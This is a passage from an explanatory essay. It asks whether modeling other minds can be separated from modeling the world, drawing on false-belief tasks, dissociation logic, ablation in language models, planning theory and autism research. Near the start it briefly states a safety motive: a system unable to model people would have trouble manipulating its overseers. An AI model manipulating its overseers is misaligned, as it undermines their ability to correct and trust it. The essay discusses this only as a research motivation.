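# Is Modeling Other Minds Separable from Modeling the World in Capable Agents?

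## What does it mean to separate modeling minds from modeling the world?

Theory of mind is the ability to explain and predict what others do by attributing to them beliefs, desires, intentions and other mental states. Psychologists study it in children and in people with autism or brain injury, primatologists study it in apes, and computer scientists now study it in language models. Researchers in all three fields ask whether the ability is a distinct part of intelligence or general prediction applied to people. If it is distinct, a system might lack or lose it and still predict everything else equally well.

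Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. Anyone who followed the physical events can say that the marble is in the box. Sally will look in the basket when she returns, but predicting this requires remembering where the marble used to be and understanding that Sally believes it is still there. Could a person or a machine be excellent at locating the marble but hopeless at predicting where Sally will look?

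Some AI safety researchers hope that modeling minds can be separated from modeling the world, because a system that understood machines and materials but not people would have trouble manipulating its overseers. Psychologists care about the question because it bears on whether the human mind has a part dedicated to modeling other minds.

### The terms

The phrase "theory of mind" goes back to a 1978 article in which David Premack and Guy Woodruff asked whether chimpanzees have one. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science (OECS), primatologists answered no and set the question aside for a time, while researchers on child development took it up. Most of the evidence concerns a narrower ability called belief attribution, which means representing what another agent takes to be true, including when it is false, and using that to predict what the agent will do. Someone can have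 some theory of mind without attributing beliefs. For example, someone who reasons "Sally wants the marble, so she will go to the marble" explains her behavior by a desire, but predicts the wrong place when Sally has a false belief about where the marble is.

A world model is an internal representation of how things are and how they change, which a system uses to predict. *World Models* (2026), a survey of such systems in AI, describes them in much the same way, as compact representations of an environment that let an agent predict how it may evolve. *Do Vision-Language Models Have Internal World Models?* (2025) splits the work into two stages: the agent encodes what it observes, then extrapolates to possible future states. Formally, the model estimates

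P(Sₜ | S₁, a₁, …, Sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁),

the probability of the next state S given the earlier states and the actions a.

That formula doesn't specify whether S includes Sally's mental states. On a broad reading, her belief is one more fact about the world, so belief attribution belongs to the world model by definition. Separability is the narrower question of whether one can remove beliefs from S without making predictions about everything else worse.

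### The false-belief task and the false-photograph task

The Sally-Anne story is a version of the false-belief task, which Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced in 1983. According to their abstract, which PsychTable's *Theory of Mind* page reproduces, a child watches a character put an object in location x. While the character is away, someone moves the object to location y, and the child must show where the character will look for it on returning. None of the three- to four-year-olds pointed to x in both stories, compared with 86% of the six- to nine-year-olds.

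The belief has to be false for the test to work. If Sally had watched Anne move the marble, a child could correctly answer "in the box" with or without thinking about Sally. *Social cognitive impairment and autism* (Leekam, 2016) describes the task as a test of whether someone can understand another person's representation of a situation independently of the situation itself.

A wrong answer is harder to interpret. The child may have forgotten where the object started, or may be unable to suppress what they know about where it is now. The child may also have trouble with metarepresentation, which means representing something *as* a representation, such as a belief, a picture or a sign. Deborah Zaitchik designed the false-photograph task (1990) to make the same demands without requiring the child to reason about a mind. Someone photographs a person lying on a mat. While the photograph develops,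 a second person replaces the first, and the child says who will be on the mat in the picture.

Perner, Leekam and colleagues, in *Misrepresentation and Referential Confusion*, matched the two tasks almost line by line, using a doll whose dress changes color:

| Step | False belief | False photograph |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Record | Susan sees the doll in a black dress and goes away | A Polaroid camera photographs the doll in a yellow dress |
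| Change | The dress changes to white | The dress changes to blue |
| Reality question | What color is the doll now? | What color is the doll now? |
| Memory question | What color was it when Susan saw it? | What color was it when the camera clicked? |
| Test question | What color does Susan think it is? | What color is it in the picture? |

A child who answers the reality and memory questions correctly has followed the facts. If that child then fails the question about Susan but passes the one about the picture, the failure is unlikely to come from poor memory or a general inability to set aside the present scene, and probably comes from a difficulty with reasoning about minds. Brain-imaging researchers use written versions with the same design. *Left inferior-parietal lobe activity in perspective tasks* quotes a pair in which Julia either misses an ice cream van's change of course or photographs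 the van before it drives off.

The match is imperfect, though, because, as Leekam points out, a "false" photograph is a true record of an earlier moment, whereas Sally's belief is about where the marble is now, and it is wrong. A closer match is a signpost that still points to the playground after the ice cream van has moved to the church, since the sign misrepresents the present, as a false belief does. So if someone passes the photograph task but fails the belief task, their trouble is not with outdated representations, but it could still be with misrepresentation in general.

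### Four senses of "separable"

People who say that belief reasoning is separable from the rest of cognition can mean at least four things:

- Separate representation: the system stores what Sally believes and where the marble is in different internal states.
- Separate machinery: different parts do the work, so that damage can knock out one ability and spare the other.
- Separate acquisition: a system can learn one without learning the other.
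- Free removal: one can take belief attribution out, and the system's other predictions stay as good.

Modeling minds can be separate from modeling the world in one of these senses but not in another. For example, a clerk might keep a ledger of a room, with one column for where each object is and another for where Sally thinks it is. The columns are separate representations, but they share machinery because the same clerk fills in both, and if the clerk falls ill, neither gets updated. They can be acquired separately, since a trainee could learn to keep the object column without ever hearing of the other. If Sally's column is crossed out, the object column stays accurate for as long as she is out of the room. When she returns, where she walks and what she picks up depend on what she believes, so the clerk gets worse at predicting where objects will be, even though the two columns never overlapped.

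Evidence for one sense is therefore weak evidence for another, yet researchers do conflate them. *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients and Where They Don't* (2026) warns against one such conflation. Many studies show that the internal states of language models correlate with brain activity. This correlation demonstrates similar representations, but it cannot show whether the stages of processing are separable.

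### What a dissociation can show

The standard evidence that two abilities rely on separate machinery is a dissociation, in which damage impairs one ability but spares the other. A single dissociation is easy to misread, because the impaired ability may just be the harder one. For example, Chater and Ganis (1991) point out that some patients can walk but not run, while presumably none can run but not walk. Running is harder than walking, so this pattern doesn't require a separate system for running.

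In 1955, the neuropsychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber proposed a stronger pattern, in which one patient is normal on task I and impaired on task II, and another patient shows the reverse. Davies's *Double Dissociation* (2010) describes this pattern and gives an early example from memory research. After surgery on both temporal lobes, the patient HM could not commit new events to long-term memory but could still repeat six digits. After a head injury, the patient KF could repeat only the first of two digits but learned new word pairs normally. The dominant theory until then held that everything enters long-term memory through short-term memory, so someone with KF's short-term memory should not have been able to learn the pairs normally.

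Even the double pattern can come from a single system, a warning Davies passes on from the neuropsychologist Tim Shallice. In an invented example, one system performs both tasks. As damage increases, performance on task II falls steadily, while performance on task I holds up well and then collapses. Patient A, with 30% damage, scores 95 on task I and 70 on task II. Patient B, with 90% damage, scores 2 on task I and 10 on task II. A does better on task I than on task II, and B does the reverse, but A does better than B on both tasks. We can rule out this single-system explanation only if A does better than B on task I and B does better than A on task II.

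A double dissociation can also arise without two separate systems. Chater, in *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?* (2003), imagines one person allergic to prawns and another allergic to peanuts. Inferring separate systems for digesting prawns and peanuts would be a mistake, because the two foods share nearly the whole route and differ only in some small late step. Back-up strategies can mislead too: someone with an injured right hand can still pick fruit with the left but cannot write with it. Davies accepts that a double dissociation does not logically entail separate modules. Davies treats the argument as an inference to the best explanation, like most arguments in science, with a double dissociation as evidence that favors some theories over others.

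Chater's point counts against some senses of separability more than others. If belief reasoning shares all but one small component with other reasoning, calling it a separate system is misleading. But if nothing else depends on that component's output, disabling it would still remove belief reasoning and little else, which is all that free removal requires.

Difficulty is one of three recurring confounds in comparing the belief and photograph tasks. The photograph task controls for it well, since children in the study by Perner and colleagues passed it slightly less often than the belief task (45% against 56%). If a group fails the belief task but passes the photograph task, difficulty alone therefore doesn't explain the failure.

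Another is language. A test question such as "What color does Susan think it is?" embeds one sentence in another, and some children may find the grammar hard. Matching the wording across tasks does not remove the problem, because people also differ in how they learned about minds. *Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding* notes that deaf children whose hearing parents do not sign reliably pass false-photograph tasks but struggle with false-belief tasks. Their late access to language may explain the difficulty.

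The last confound is shared input, since both questions about Sally's marble depend on having noticed and remembered the move. Someone who loses track of the story will fail both, and this joint failure is no evidence that one mechanism answers both. Researchers ask reality and memory questions to catch such cases.

A system can also pass a theory of mind test without modeling minds. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, distinguish matching people's answers from matching the computation people use to reach them. They compare the Sally-Anne task with the mirror test, in which an animal with a red dot on its forehead passes if it touches its own head. An engineer could program a robot to raise an arm to its forehead whenever it detects a red dot, and the robot would pass without recognizing itself. Likewise, a system with the rule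 "name the first place in the story" would always answer correctly where Sally will look.

### How researchers look inside a language model

With language models, researchers can inspect and disable the internal parts directly. A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the text so far. The network has a stack of layers. At each token's position, the network keeps a long list of numbers, called activations, and each layer reads those numbers and adds to them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the running total of these additions as a shared channel through which the parts of the network pass information. Each layer has several attention heads, which mainly move information between positions. To complete "Sally will look in the", for instance, some heads have to copy "basket" from earlier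 in the story.

Perplexity measures how badly the model predicts ordinary text. If the model gave probability pᵢ to the token that actually came next at position i, then over N tokens

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ).

Lower perplexity is better, and a perplexity of 10 means that the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

Probing is the usual test for separate representation. Researchers train a simple classifier to read some fact, such as where Sally thinks the marble is, from the model's activations. If the classifier succeeds, the activations contain the information, but the model may not use it. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) cites earlier work that erased the information a probe had found and then measured the model's behavior. The probe's accuracy was a poor predictor of how much the model relied on that information.

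Claims about a model's internal mechanisms require a causal intervention, in which researchers change the activations and see how the output changes. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) distinguishes two kinds. Patching replaces an activation with one from a run on a different input, such as a story in which Sally saw the move. Ablation sets the activation to zero or to an average value, effectively disabling that part of the model.

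Probes and interventions can give conflicting evidence. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied an image network that counts objects. In its final layers, a probe could read the total with over 90% accuracy from the image patches that contained objects, but replacing the activations at those patches had no effect on the network's answer. In the middle layers, the probe was much less accurate on the same patches, yet replacing their activations changed the answer.

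Whether ablation can separate two abilities also depends on what one ablates. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, trained small networks on several tasks, including responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus and judging which of two stimuli is stronger. In one type of network, most neurons took part in both of these tasks. Ablating the neurons that seemed most specialized did so much collateral damage that the score for double dissociation was 0.00. Ablating directions that each spanned many neurons raised the score to 0.37, and a more flexible choice of directions raised it to 0.47. Two abilities can therefore share nearly all their neurons and still be separable, so a failed attempt to remove one without harming the other may only mean that the wrong components were ablated.

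Free removal is the hardest of the four to establish, because perplexity averages over all text. Suppose one token in a thousand depends on somebody's false belief, and an ablation cuts the model's probability for those tokens from 0.5 to 0.05. The average of −ln p rises by about 0.0023, and a perplexity of 10 becomes roughly 10.02. A model could lose most of its ability to track false beliefs with almost no change in perplexity, so the tests after an ablation have to include cases where the outcome depends on what someone believes.

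## Does accurate prediction require representing what others believe?

Where Sally looks for her marble depends on where she believes it is. Philosophers have disputed since the 1970s whether predicting her well requires representing that belief. Primatologists have argued about the same question when interpreting chimpanzee behavior, and since 2025 computer scientists have proved theorems that bear on it. Much of the dispute comes from failing to distinguish a predictor that lacks the concept of a belief from one that lacks the information a belief carries.

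### Dennett's Martians and Churchland's replacement

The philosopher Daniel Dennett imagines Martians who predict human behavior using only physics, without the concept of belief. One of them watches a stockbroker order 500 shares of General Motors and correctly predicts the exact motions of the broker's fingers on the phone and the exact vibrations of the broker's vocal cords. If such a predictor is possible in principle, accurate prediction doesn't require the concept of belief.

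In a passage in Lancaster University's *The intentional stance*, Dennett replies that the Martians would still miss something real. Indefinitely many other finger movements, even a different person's, could have replaced the broker's without changing what the market did next. Someone who knows that the broker wants the shares and believes a phone call will get them can group those movements, while the Martians would see only unrelated events that happen to have the same result.

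Grouping them also makes prediction easier. Dennett's essay "True Believers", excerpted in Lancaster University's *Instrumentalism 2*, describes a person who gets out of a car and fetches a bottle from a shop. An Earthling knows at once that this person will get back in. A Martian has to track a huge number of physical interactions to make the same prediction, and couldn't explain the Earthling's success. Dennett had also argued in *Intentional Systems* (1971) that predicting a chess computer's next move from its physical parts would involve more variables than any calculator could handle. People use physical explanations mainly when the machine breaks down, for instance because someone has unplugged it.

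It matters for separability that the Martians' model of the room covers every neuron in Sally's brain, including whatever in those neurons will send her to the basket. If they deleted that part, they would predict the motion of her arm incorrectly. They have no variable for her belief, but they do have that information, so they are not an example of a system that predicts her behavior without it.

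Paul Churchland doubted that talk of beliefs is the best shortcut for predicting behavior. In "Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes" (1981), he treats everyday psychology as an empirical theory, and a poor one. He argues that it explains little about sleep, learning, memory or mental illness, and has hardly changed since the ancient Greeks. A mature neuroscience might replace it, much as oxygen chemistry replaced phlogiston theory. The new theory might have no category for "believes that the marble is in the basket".

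This is possible, but the replacement would have to predict Sally at least as well as belief talk does, so it would have to distinguish a Sally who watched the move from a Sally who missed it. Whatever state marked that difference would function as a belief in this case, even if it looked nothing like one elsewhere. Dennett doesn't need the brain to contain parts that correspond to beliefs either. As the Lancaster notes explain, a pattern in someone's behavior can be real without a similar pattern in their brain activity. In *Real Patterns* (1991), Dennett defends comparing beliefs to centers of gravity, which physicists use in calculations without expecting to find one inside the object.

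The Martian argument works only for a predictor with unlimited detail and computing power. A limited predictor needs compact variables that carry roughly the same information as beliefs.

### One belief variable or many rules?

How much a belief variable simplifies prediction depends on how many observations and predictions it connects. In *When does smart behaviour-reading become mind-reading?* (1996), the primatologist Andrew Whiten proposed that we think of mental states as intervening variables, each a single internal quantity that links many observations to many predictions.

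Suppose Sally can find out where the marble is in four ways: she sees the move, hears the lid of the box, gets a message from a friend, or checks the basket. Five of her actions depend on what she finds out: where she looks, where she points, what she tells her brother, which container she locks, and which one she takes home. An observer who links each source directly to each action needs 4 × 5 = 20 rules. An observer who first works out where Sally thinks the marble is, and predicts her actions from that, needs only 4 + 5 = 9. If a fifth source is added, such as a security camera, the first observer needs five more rules and the second needs one.

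In small cases, the belief variable saves no connections. With two sources and two actions, observers with and without it both need four, and with one of each, the variable adds a connection. Hoffman (2003), in *A Reading of Andrew Whiten's When Does Smart Behavior-Reading Become Mind-Reading*, finds the same pattern in Whiten's examples. People usually call the behavioral account more parsimonious in simple situations, but the mental account becomes the more parsimonious one as situations get more complex. The variable must also hold enough detail. If Sally only half trusts her friend, an observer who records just "basket" or "box" will lose information about how confident she is.

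Primatologists have fought over whether chimpanzees use such a variable. Fitzpatrick, in *The Primate Mindreading Controversy*, describes the central experiment, which Brian Hare and colleagues published in 2000. They released a dominant and a subordinate chimpanzee into a room with two pieces of food, one in the open and one behind a barrier where only the subordinate could see it. Dominant chimpanzees tend to take all the food they can and punish subordinates who challenge them. The subordinates preferred the hidden piece, even when the dominant's door stayed shut until they had chosen. When the barrier was transparent, the preference vanished. The experimenters concluded that chimpanzees know what others can see. (This concerns seeing and not false belief, but the logic of the dispute is the same.)

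Daniel Povinelli and Jennifer Vonk objected that no experiment of this kind could show it. A subordinate cannot observe seeing. It can only observe a barrier and a pair of eyes, and it could follow a rule that dominants rarely go for food when something opaque stands between the food and their eyes. Andrews (2016), in *Snipping or Editing?*, sets out the two chains of inference that Povinelli and Vonk compare:

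- Behavior-reading: present behavior + known regularities → future behavior
- Mindreading: present behavior + known regularities → beliefs and desires → future behavior

On this view, a mindreader has to know all the behavioral regularities anyway and then adds a step.

Michael Tomasello and Josep Call answered that the rule has to change with every experiment. In a later study, a human experimenter sat in a booth looking straight ahead, with food on both sides. Chimpanzees could steal the food by reaching through an opaque or a transparent tunnel, and they preferred the opaque one. A rule about barriers between eyes and food does not cover this, because the experimenter could see both pieces and the chimpanzees had to hide their own reach.

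Fitzpatrick thinks Tomasello and Call have the stronger argument, and counting the rules shows why. Povinelli and Vonk are right that a mindreader still has to connect each observable cue to something, which is what the four links into the variable do. But they also claim that a mindreader must make all the inferences of a behavior-reader plus some more, which would mean twenty rules and an extra step. With the variable, the twenty rules are no longer necessary.

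Andrews offers a better defense, arguing that a behavior-reader can have a unifying variable too. It could group being seen and being heard under "detection", in the sense that litmus paper detects acid without having a mind. This undercuts a test that the philosopher Elliott Sober proposed. Sober expected mindreaders' choice of an opaque tunnel to correlate with their choice of a quiet trapdoor over a noisy one, because one idea ("the competitor will notice me") would explain both choices. A behavior-reading chimpanzee with a concept of detection would show the same correlation.

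Povinelli and Vonk had suggested a stricter test, first proposed by the psychologist Cecilia Heyes. A chimpanzee tries on two pairs of goggles and learns that the blue pair is opaque and the red pair is transparent. It then has to choose whether to steal from someone wearing the blue pair or someone wearing the red pair. Because it has never watched anyone in goggles, it can't rely on what it has learned about how others behave in them. Andrews replies that the chimpanzee may have learned only that it can't *do* things in blue goggles, and may expect that others can't either.

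The difference is now very small. Penn and Povinelli conceded in 2007 that an animal has a variable for mental states if it can treat outwardly different behaviors as one class because the same cognitive state produces them. By that standard, "detection" may already be such a variable under another name. Two cautions apply to settling the matter by experiment. Clatterbuck, in *Using Causal Models to Think about Mindreading*, points out that formal criteria for balancing fit against complexity explain why intervening variables are useful but don't provide a way to test for them. Halina (2015), in *Inference and Error in Comparative Psychology*, argues that the mere ability to construct an alternative explanation doesn't weaken the evidence for mindreading or provide good evidence for the alternative.

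### Planning around another agent's beliefs

Researchers in automated planning have a precise version of the problem. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) describes an agent that cannot see the full state of its environment. The agent assigns a probability to every possible state and updates those probabilities after each action and observation. These researchers call that set of probabilities the agent's "belief."

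In the tiger game, a standard example, a tiger sits behind one of two doors and a prize behind the other. The agent gains 10 points for opening the prize door and loses 100 for opening the tiger's. It can also give up 1 point to listen for a growl, which it hears from the correct side 85% of the time. In the last round, opening a door is better than listening only if the agent is more than 90% sure where the tiger is.

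In a version with two agents, the tiger's position becomes random again whenever either agent opens a door. Two growls from the left normally make the first agent 97% sure that the tiger is on the left. But if the second agent opened a door between the growls, the earlier growl is no longer evidence of where the tiger is, and the first agent should be only 85% sure, which is not enough to risk opening a door. So a good estimate of the tiger's position, a physical fact, depends on whether the second agent has opened a door, and that depends on where the second agent believes the tiger is.

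An ordinary POMDP can only treat the other player as noise, for instance as a fixed 10% chance per turn that either door opens. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi (2005), in *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings*, show that this makes the agent's policy worse and prevents it from learning about the other player over repeated rounds. Their alternative, the interactive POMDP, enlarges the state that agent *i* has to track:

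ISᵢ = S × Mⱼ

S is the set of physical states and Mⱼ the set of possible models of the other agent, *j*. Each model specifies what *j* has observed so far, how *j* turns observations into actions, and how the environment determines what *j* observes. In an "intentional" model, *j* is a rational agent with preferences and a belief bⱼ. That belief can range over physical states and models of *i*, the agent modeling *j*, so beliefs can nest indefinitely.

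After each move, agent *i* updates its probabilities as follows:

1. For each combination of a physical state and a model of *j*, it predicts what *j* would have done, given *j*'s belief and preferences.
2. It combines that action with its own to predict how the physical state changed.
3. For each possible new state, it works out what *j* would have observed and how *j* would have revised bⱼ.
4. It weights every resulting combination by how well that combination predicts what *i* itself observed, and rescales the weights to sum to one.

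The same update lets an observer infer beliefs from behavior. Suppose the observer thinks there is a 20% chance that Sally missed the marble being moved out of the basket, and that she goes to where she last saw it 95% of the time. If she walks to the basket, the probability that she missed the move rises to 83%. The observer can then predict what she will say about the marble.

Modeling other agents' beliefs takes a lot of computation. According to *Interactive POMDP Lite* (2013), the joint space of physical states and beliefs can be infinite, the number of possible policies grows exponentially with the planning horizon, and nested reasoning makes both problems worse. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi limit the nesting to a finite level *l*. With at most M models at each level, the agent still has to solve on the order of Mˡ ordinary POMDPs, or about a thousand for ten models and three levels.

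The framework doesn't settle whether the agent needs to represent *j*'s beliefs in particular. Mⱼ also includes "subintentional" models, which attribute no beliefs or preferences to *j*. One of them assumes that *j* picks every action equally often. A more powerful one, a finite-state controller, represents *j* as moving among a fixed set of internal states in response to observations and acting according to the current state. Such a controller is the formal counterpart of Povinelli's behavior rules. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi also prove that probabilities over S × Mⱼ are sufficient, in that they preserve everything useful in *i*'s past observations, but this doesn't show that a good agent must have anything like them.

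### What must a capable agent have learned?

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a result of this stronger kind. Their agent receives a goal, which may be a sequence of up to *n* steps or a choice among such sequences. For every goal, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times that of the best possible agent. They show that one can then calculate an estimate P̂ of every transition probability P in the environment from the agent's choices alone, with an error of at most

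|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

The proof gives the agent either-or goals. Suppose pulling a lever opens a door with some probability P. With its first action, the agent must commit to one of two goals for a run of pulls, either that the door opens at most *k* times or that it opens more than *k* times. A competent agent chooses whichever is more likely. As *k* increases, its choice switches near the expected number of openings, so we can estimate P from the switching point.

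If an agent handles goals of 101 steps with δ = 0.1, one can recover a transition probability of one half from its choices with a maximum error of about 0.075. For a probability of 0.001, the maximum error is about 0.005, nearly five times the probability itself, so the agent may not have learned about rare transitions at all. Richens and colleagues also prove that one cannot recover any transition probabilities from the choices of agents that optimize only for the immediate result of an action.

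The theorem may not apply to beliefs. It assumes a finite environment with fixed transition probabilities, where the agent can reach any state from any other. It also assumes that the agent observes the full state, but nobody observes Sally's belief. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear what an agent would have to learn about hidden variables.

We could try to avoid this problem by adding something observable to the state that determines what Sally believes, such as whether she was in the room during the move. If the other assumptions hold, a general agent must then have learned that she tends to go to the basket if she was out and to the box if she was in. But this only relates where she was to where she walks. The proof uses only the agent's choices, which would be the same whether the agent contained a belief variable or a list of rules, so the theorem guarantees that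 the agent has the information but not how the agent represents it.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) shows that the transition probabilities can be recovered without full observability, but only if the goals refer to the true states, including states the agent cannot see. In Sally's case, the goals would have to include "make Sally believe that the marble is in the box", with success depending on what she really believes. The result fails if the goals refer only to what the agent observes. In the extreme case where every state looks the same, an agent can be optimal without having any information about the world behind its observations.

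Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, gets further by asking which histories an agent's memory has to keep apart. For example, two histories can end in the same view, with Sally at the door and the marble in the box, even though she saw the marble being moved in only one of them. The agent bets on whether she will open the box. The correct bets are opposite in the two histories, and each wins 95% of the time. An agent whose memory merges the histories has to bet the same way in both, so if they are equally common it wins half the time, 47% less often than it could. In Nayebi's theorem, the minimum loss is exactly this figure multiplied by the share of tests on which such opposite bets arise. If that share is one in a thousand, the minimum loss is about 0.05%, and an agent with a slightly larger loss may well have merged the histories.

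*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion for agents that act instead of betting. If two hidden conditions require incompatible actions in the same observed situation, and good policies regularly pass through that situation, a nearly optimal agent's memory must differ between the conditions. If one action works in both, the memory can be the same. For example, someone who wants the marble can go to the box whatever Sally thinks, but someone who wants to be waiting at the container Sally opens has to keep track of what she saw. The theorem assumes the hidden condition stays fixed for a whole episode, so it fits a stable trait, such as Sally's honesty, better than a belief that changes halfway through.

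These results make information about beliefs necessary for capable agents only where the tasks depend on it.

### The cost in bits

A small example shows how large the loss from ignoring beliefs can be, and how easily a test can miss it. Someone moves a toy from a basket to a box. Its owner saw the move with probability 0.8, and searches where they last saw the toy with probability 0.95. A predictor that ignores what the owner saw can do no better than the overall average:

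P(searches the box) = 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.77.

We can score a prediction by its surprise in bits, which is −log₂ of the probability it gave to what actually happened. A fair coin flip costs one bit. The average costs per search are:

| Case | How often | Ignores what the owner saw | Tracks what the owner saw |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Owner saw the move | 80% | 0.46 bits | 0.29 bits |
| Owner missed the move | 20% | 2.03 bits | 0.29 bits |
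| All searches | 100% | 0.78 bits | 0.29 bits |

The gap is 0.49 bits per search. The predictor that ignores what the owner saw has more than two and a half times the loss of the one that takes it into account. Most of the gap comes from the fifth of cases in which the owner has a false belief. But if searches by owners make up one prediction in a thousand, the gap averages 0.0005 bits per prediction, too little to show up in an average such as perplexity.

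The example also doesn't require a variable named belief, since the rule "searches where it last saw the toy" gains the same 0.49 bits. The philosopher Stephen Butterfill and the psychologist Ian Apperly built a theory around a state of this kind, which they call registration. Roughly, an agent registers an object at the place where it last encountered it. *Minimal theory of mind* compares using such a state to avoiding poisonous food by its smell, which lets someone track toxicity, within limits, without representing it. Butterfill and Apperly regard registration as an intervening variable in Whiten's sense. A commentator in the Brains Blog's symposium on their paper objects that an observer can track registration through behavioral and situational cues, which would make registration one more behavior rule.

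The rule "where it last saw the toy" fails in some cases that a belief variable would handle, such as when a friend texts the owner that the toy is now in the box. We can patch the rule to cover messages, sounds, and an owner who finds the basket empty and infers where the toy is. Each patch either adds another rule to the predictor or moves it closer to having a variable for where the owner thinks the toy is. A test that varies only what the owner saw cannot distinguish the simple rule from belief attribution.

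A predictor with limited resources may also do better with something simpler than full belief attribution. Quillien and Taylor Davies (2025) note that storing another person's complete model of the world could take as much memory as storing one's own. Using a formal model in *Factive mindreading* (2026), they find that limited predictors often do best by tracking which facts the other agent also knows, without representing the content of its beliefs. In the toy example, such a predictor would record only whether the owner knows where the toy is. If it assigned equal probability to the two places whenever the owner didn't know, its loss would be about 0.43 bits per search, closing about 70% of the gap without representing any false beliefs.

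Ignoring beliefs doesn't make a prediction less accurate when nobody's belief affects the outcome. The melting point of an alloy, for example, is the same whatever anyone thinks. But almost every move can depend on what someone believes when an agent is trained to play against others.

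## Can people lose belief reasoning and keep the rest of their cognition?

Some autistic children and some people with brain damage fail false-belief tasks while doing well on many other tasks. How separable belief reasoning looks in them depends on which other ability it is compared with. There is fairly good evidence that a person can struggle to understand other people's minds and still understand physical causes, and that a person can lose grammar and still reason about beliefs. There is much less evidence that a person can lose the ability to reason about beliefs and still reason normally about misleading signs and photographs.

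### Autistic children on beliefs and photographs

In 1985, Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith gave the Sally-Anne task to 20 autistic children, 14 children with Down syndrome and 27 typically developing preschoolers. Every child could say where the marble was and where it had been. About 85% of each of the other two groups also correctly said where Sally would look, but 16 of the 20 autistic children said she would look where the marble really was.

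The Transmitter's *1985 paper on the theory of mind* points out that the autistic children might have failed simply because the task is hard. Leslie and Laila Thaiss tested this in 1992 by giving both the belief task and the photograph task to autistic participants and typical four-year-olds. A textbook figure from Macmillan shows that the autistic group did much better on the photograph task than on the belief task, while the four-year-olds did better on the belief task. Other researchers found the same pattern in autistic participants with photographs in 1991 and with drawings in 1992.

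The four-year-olds' results suggest that the belief task is not simply the harder of the two. Because the autistic group showed the opposite pattern, the comparison suggested that autistic children have a problem with beliefs in particular.

### Physics without psychology

In 1986, Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith also compared reasoning about minds with reasoning about physical causes, by asking children to arrange pictures into stories. Autistic children ordered stories about physical causes better than children of the same mental age did. But the autistic children were older, so they may just have had more experience of the physical world.

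Baron-Cohen, Wheelwright and colleagues, in *Studies of Theory of Mind*, later tested 15 boys with Asperger syndrome, then a separate diagnosis for autistic people with no early delay in language or general ability. The boys were 8 to 14 years old and took two tests:

- Physics: 20 multiple-choice questions that a child could answer from everyday experience of how things work. The boys averaged 16.3, compared with 10.6 for 63 boys and 9.9 for 40 girls aged 12 to 13 at ordinary schools.
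- Eyes: 28 photographs of the area around a person's eyes, each with four words for what the person might be thinking or feeling. The boys averaged 12.6. Typical children aged 10 to 12 averaged 20 to 21, and girls aged 6 to 8 averaged 12.5.

The boys could tell almost perfectly from the same photographs whether the person was male or female, so they were looking at the eyes.

The gap is large in both directions, but the Eyes test measures how well someone reads a face. A person could be bad at that and still work out where Sally will look. The boys also scored well above 7, the score expected from guessing, so they had some ability to read faces. Their physics scores may partly reflect their interests, which included machines, vehicles and electricity. Baron-Cohen and colleagues also take seriously the possibility that the boys were good at physics because they attended closely to detail.

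Among the 15 boys, those with higher physics scores tended to have lower Eyes scores (a correlation of −0.63). If the two abilities were fully independent, their scores should not correlate. One explanation is that a boy who finds objects easier to understand than people spends more time with objects, and so gets better at physics and falls further behind in understanding people.

The study supports the view that people can acquire the two abilities separately, since these boys had learned a lot about mechanics but much less than usual about reading minds from faces. It provides little evidence about whether people can lose belief reasoning without losing other abilities. The physics questions were about physical causes, so a high score doesn't show that someone could predict where objects will end up when people with false beliefs are moving them.

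Patients with brain injuries provide some further support. Apperly, Samson and Humphreys (2005), in *Domain-specificity and theory of mind*, cite patients who made errors about beliefs but could infer that ink they saw splashing from an inkpot would later be on the table. Apperly and colleagues warn that this inference is much simpler than one about a false belief. People can therefore still understand physical causes when their belief reasoning fails, but there is weaker evidence that they can solve physical problems as complicated as the belief task.

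### Why the photograph may be too easy

The photograph result has not held up as well. Perner and Leekam objected that the photograph is outdated rather than false, so a child can answer by recalling the earlier scene and ignoring the present one.

James Russell and colleagues suspected in 1999 that the photograph task also requires less self-control than the false-belief task. Because a photograph is a physical object and a belief is invisible, children may find it easier to set aside what they see in front of them when the question is about a photograph. *Testing the domain-specificity of a theory of mind deficit in brain-injured patients* (Apperly, Samson and colleagues, 2007) describes how Russell's group tested this. Russell's group photographed a scene with no object in it, then added an object before asking about the picture, which left less to notice in the photograph and more in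 the real scene. Autistic children did no better on this version than on the false-belief task, although they did better on the standard photograph task.

The typical four-year-olds may instead have had trouble with photographs because they misunderstood the question. A child who hears "In this photograph, where is the marble?" may take it to mean where the marble is now. When Virginia Slaughter pointed at the face-down photograph while asking, three- to four-year-olds did better on photographs than on beliefs. This casts doubt on the other half of the original contrast. If typical children also find a clear photograph question easier than a belief question, the autistic pattern could come from the difference in difficulty between the two tasks.

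Slaughter also found that children's scores on the two tasks didn't correlate, and that training on one didn't improve scores on the other. This could mean that reasoning about beliefs and reasoning about representations in general use different abilities, or that photographs are a poor test of whether children understand misrepresentation.

False signs, which misrepresent the present just as false beliefs do, help decide between these readings. Leekam reports that typical children's scores on false-sign and false-belief tasks correlate strongly, even after controlling for age and photograph-task scores. Training children aged three to five on one task can also improve their performance on the other. Autistic 10-year-olds did as badly on a related false-signal task as on false-belief tasks.

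These tasks still required a lot of language, so Iao and Leekam (2014), in *Nonspecificity and theory of mind*, used a version without it:

1. The child learns that an electric arrow turns toward whichever of two boxes contains an object.
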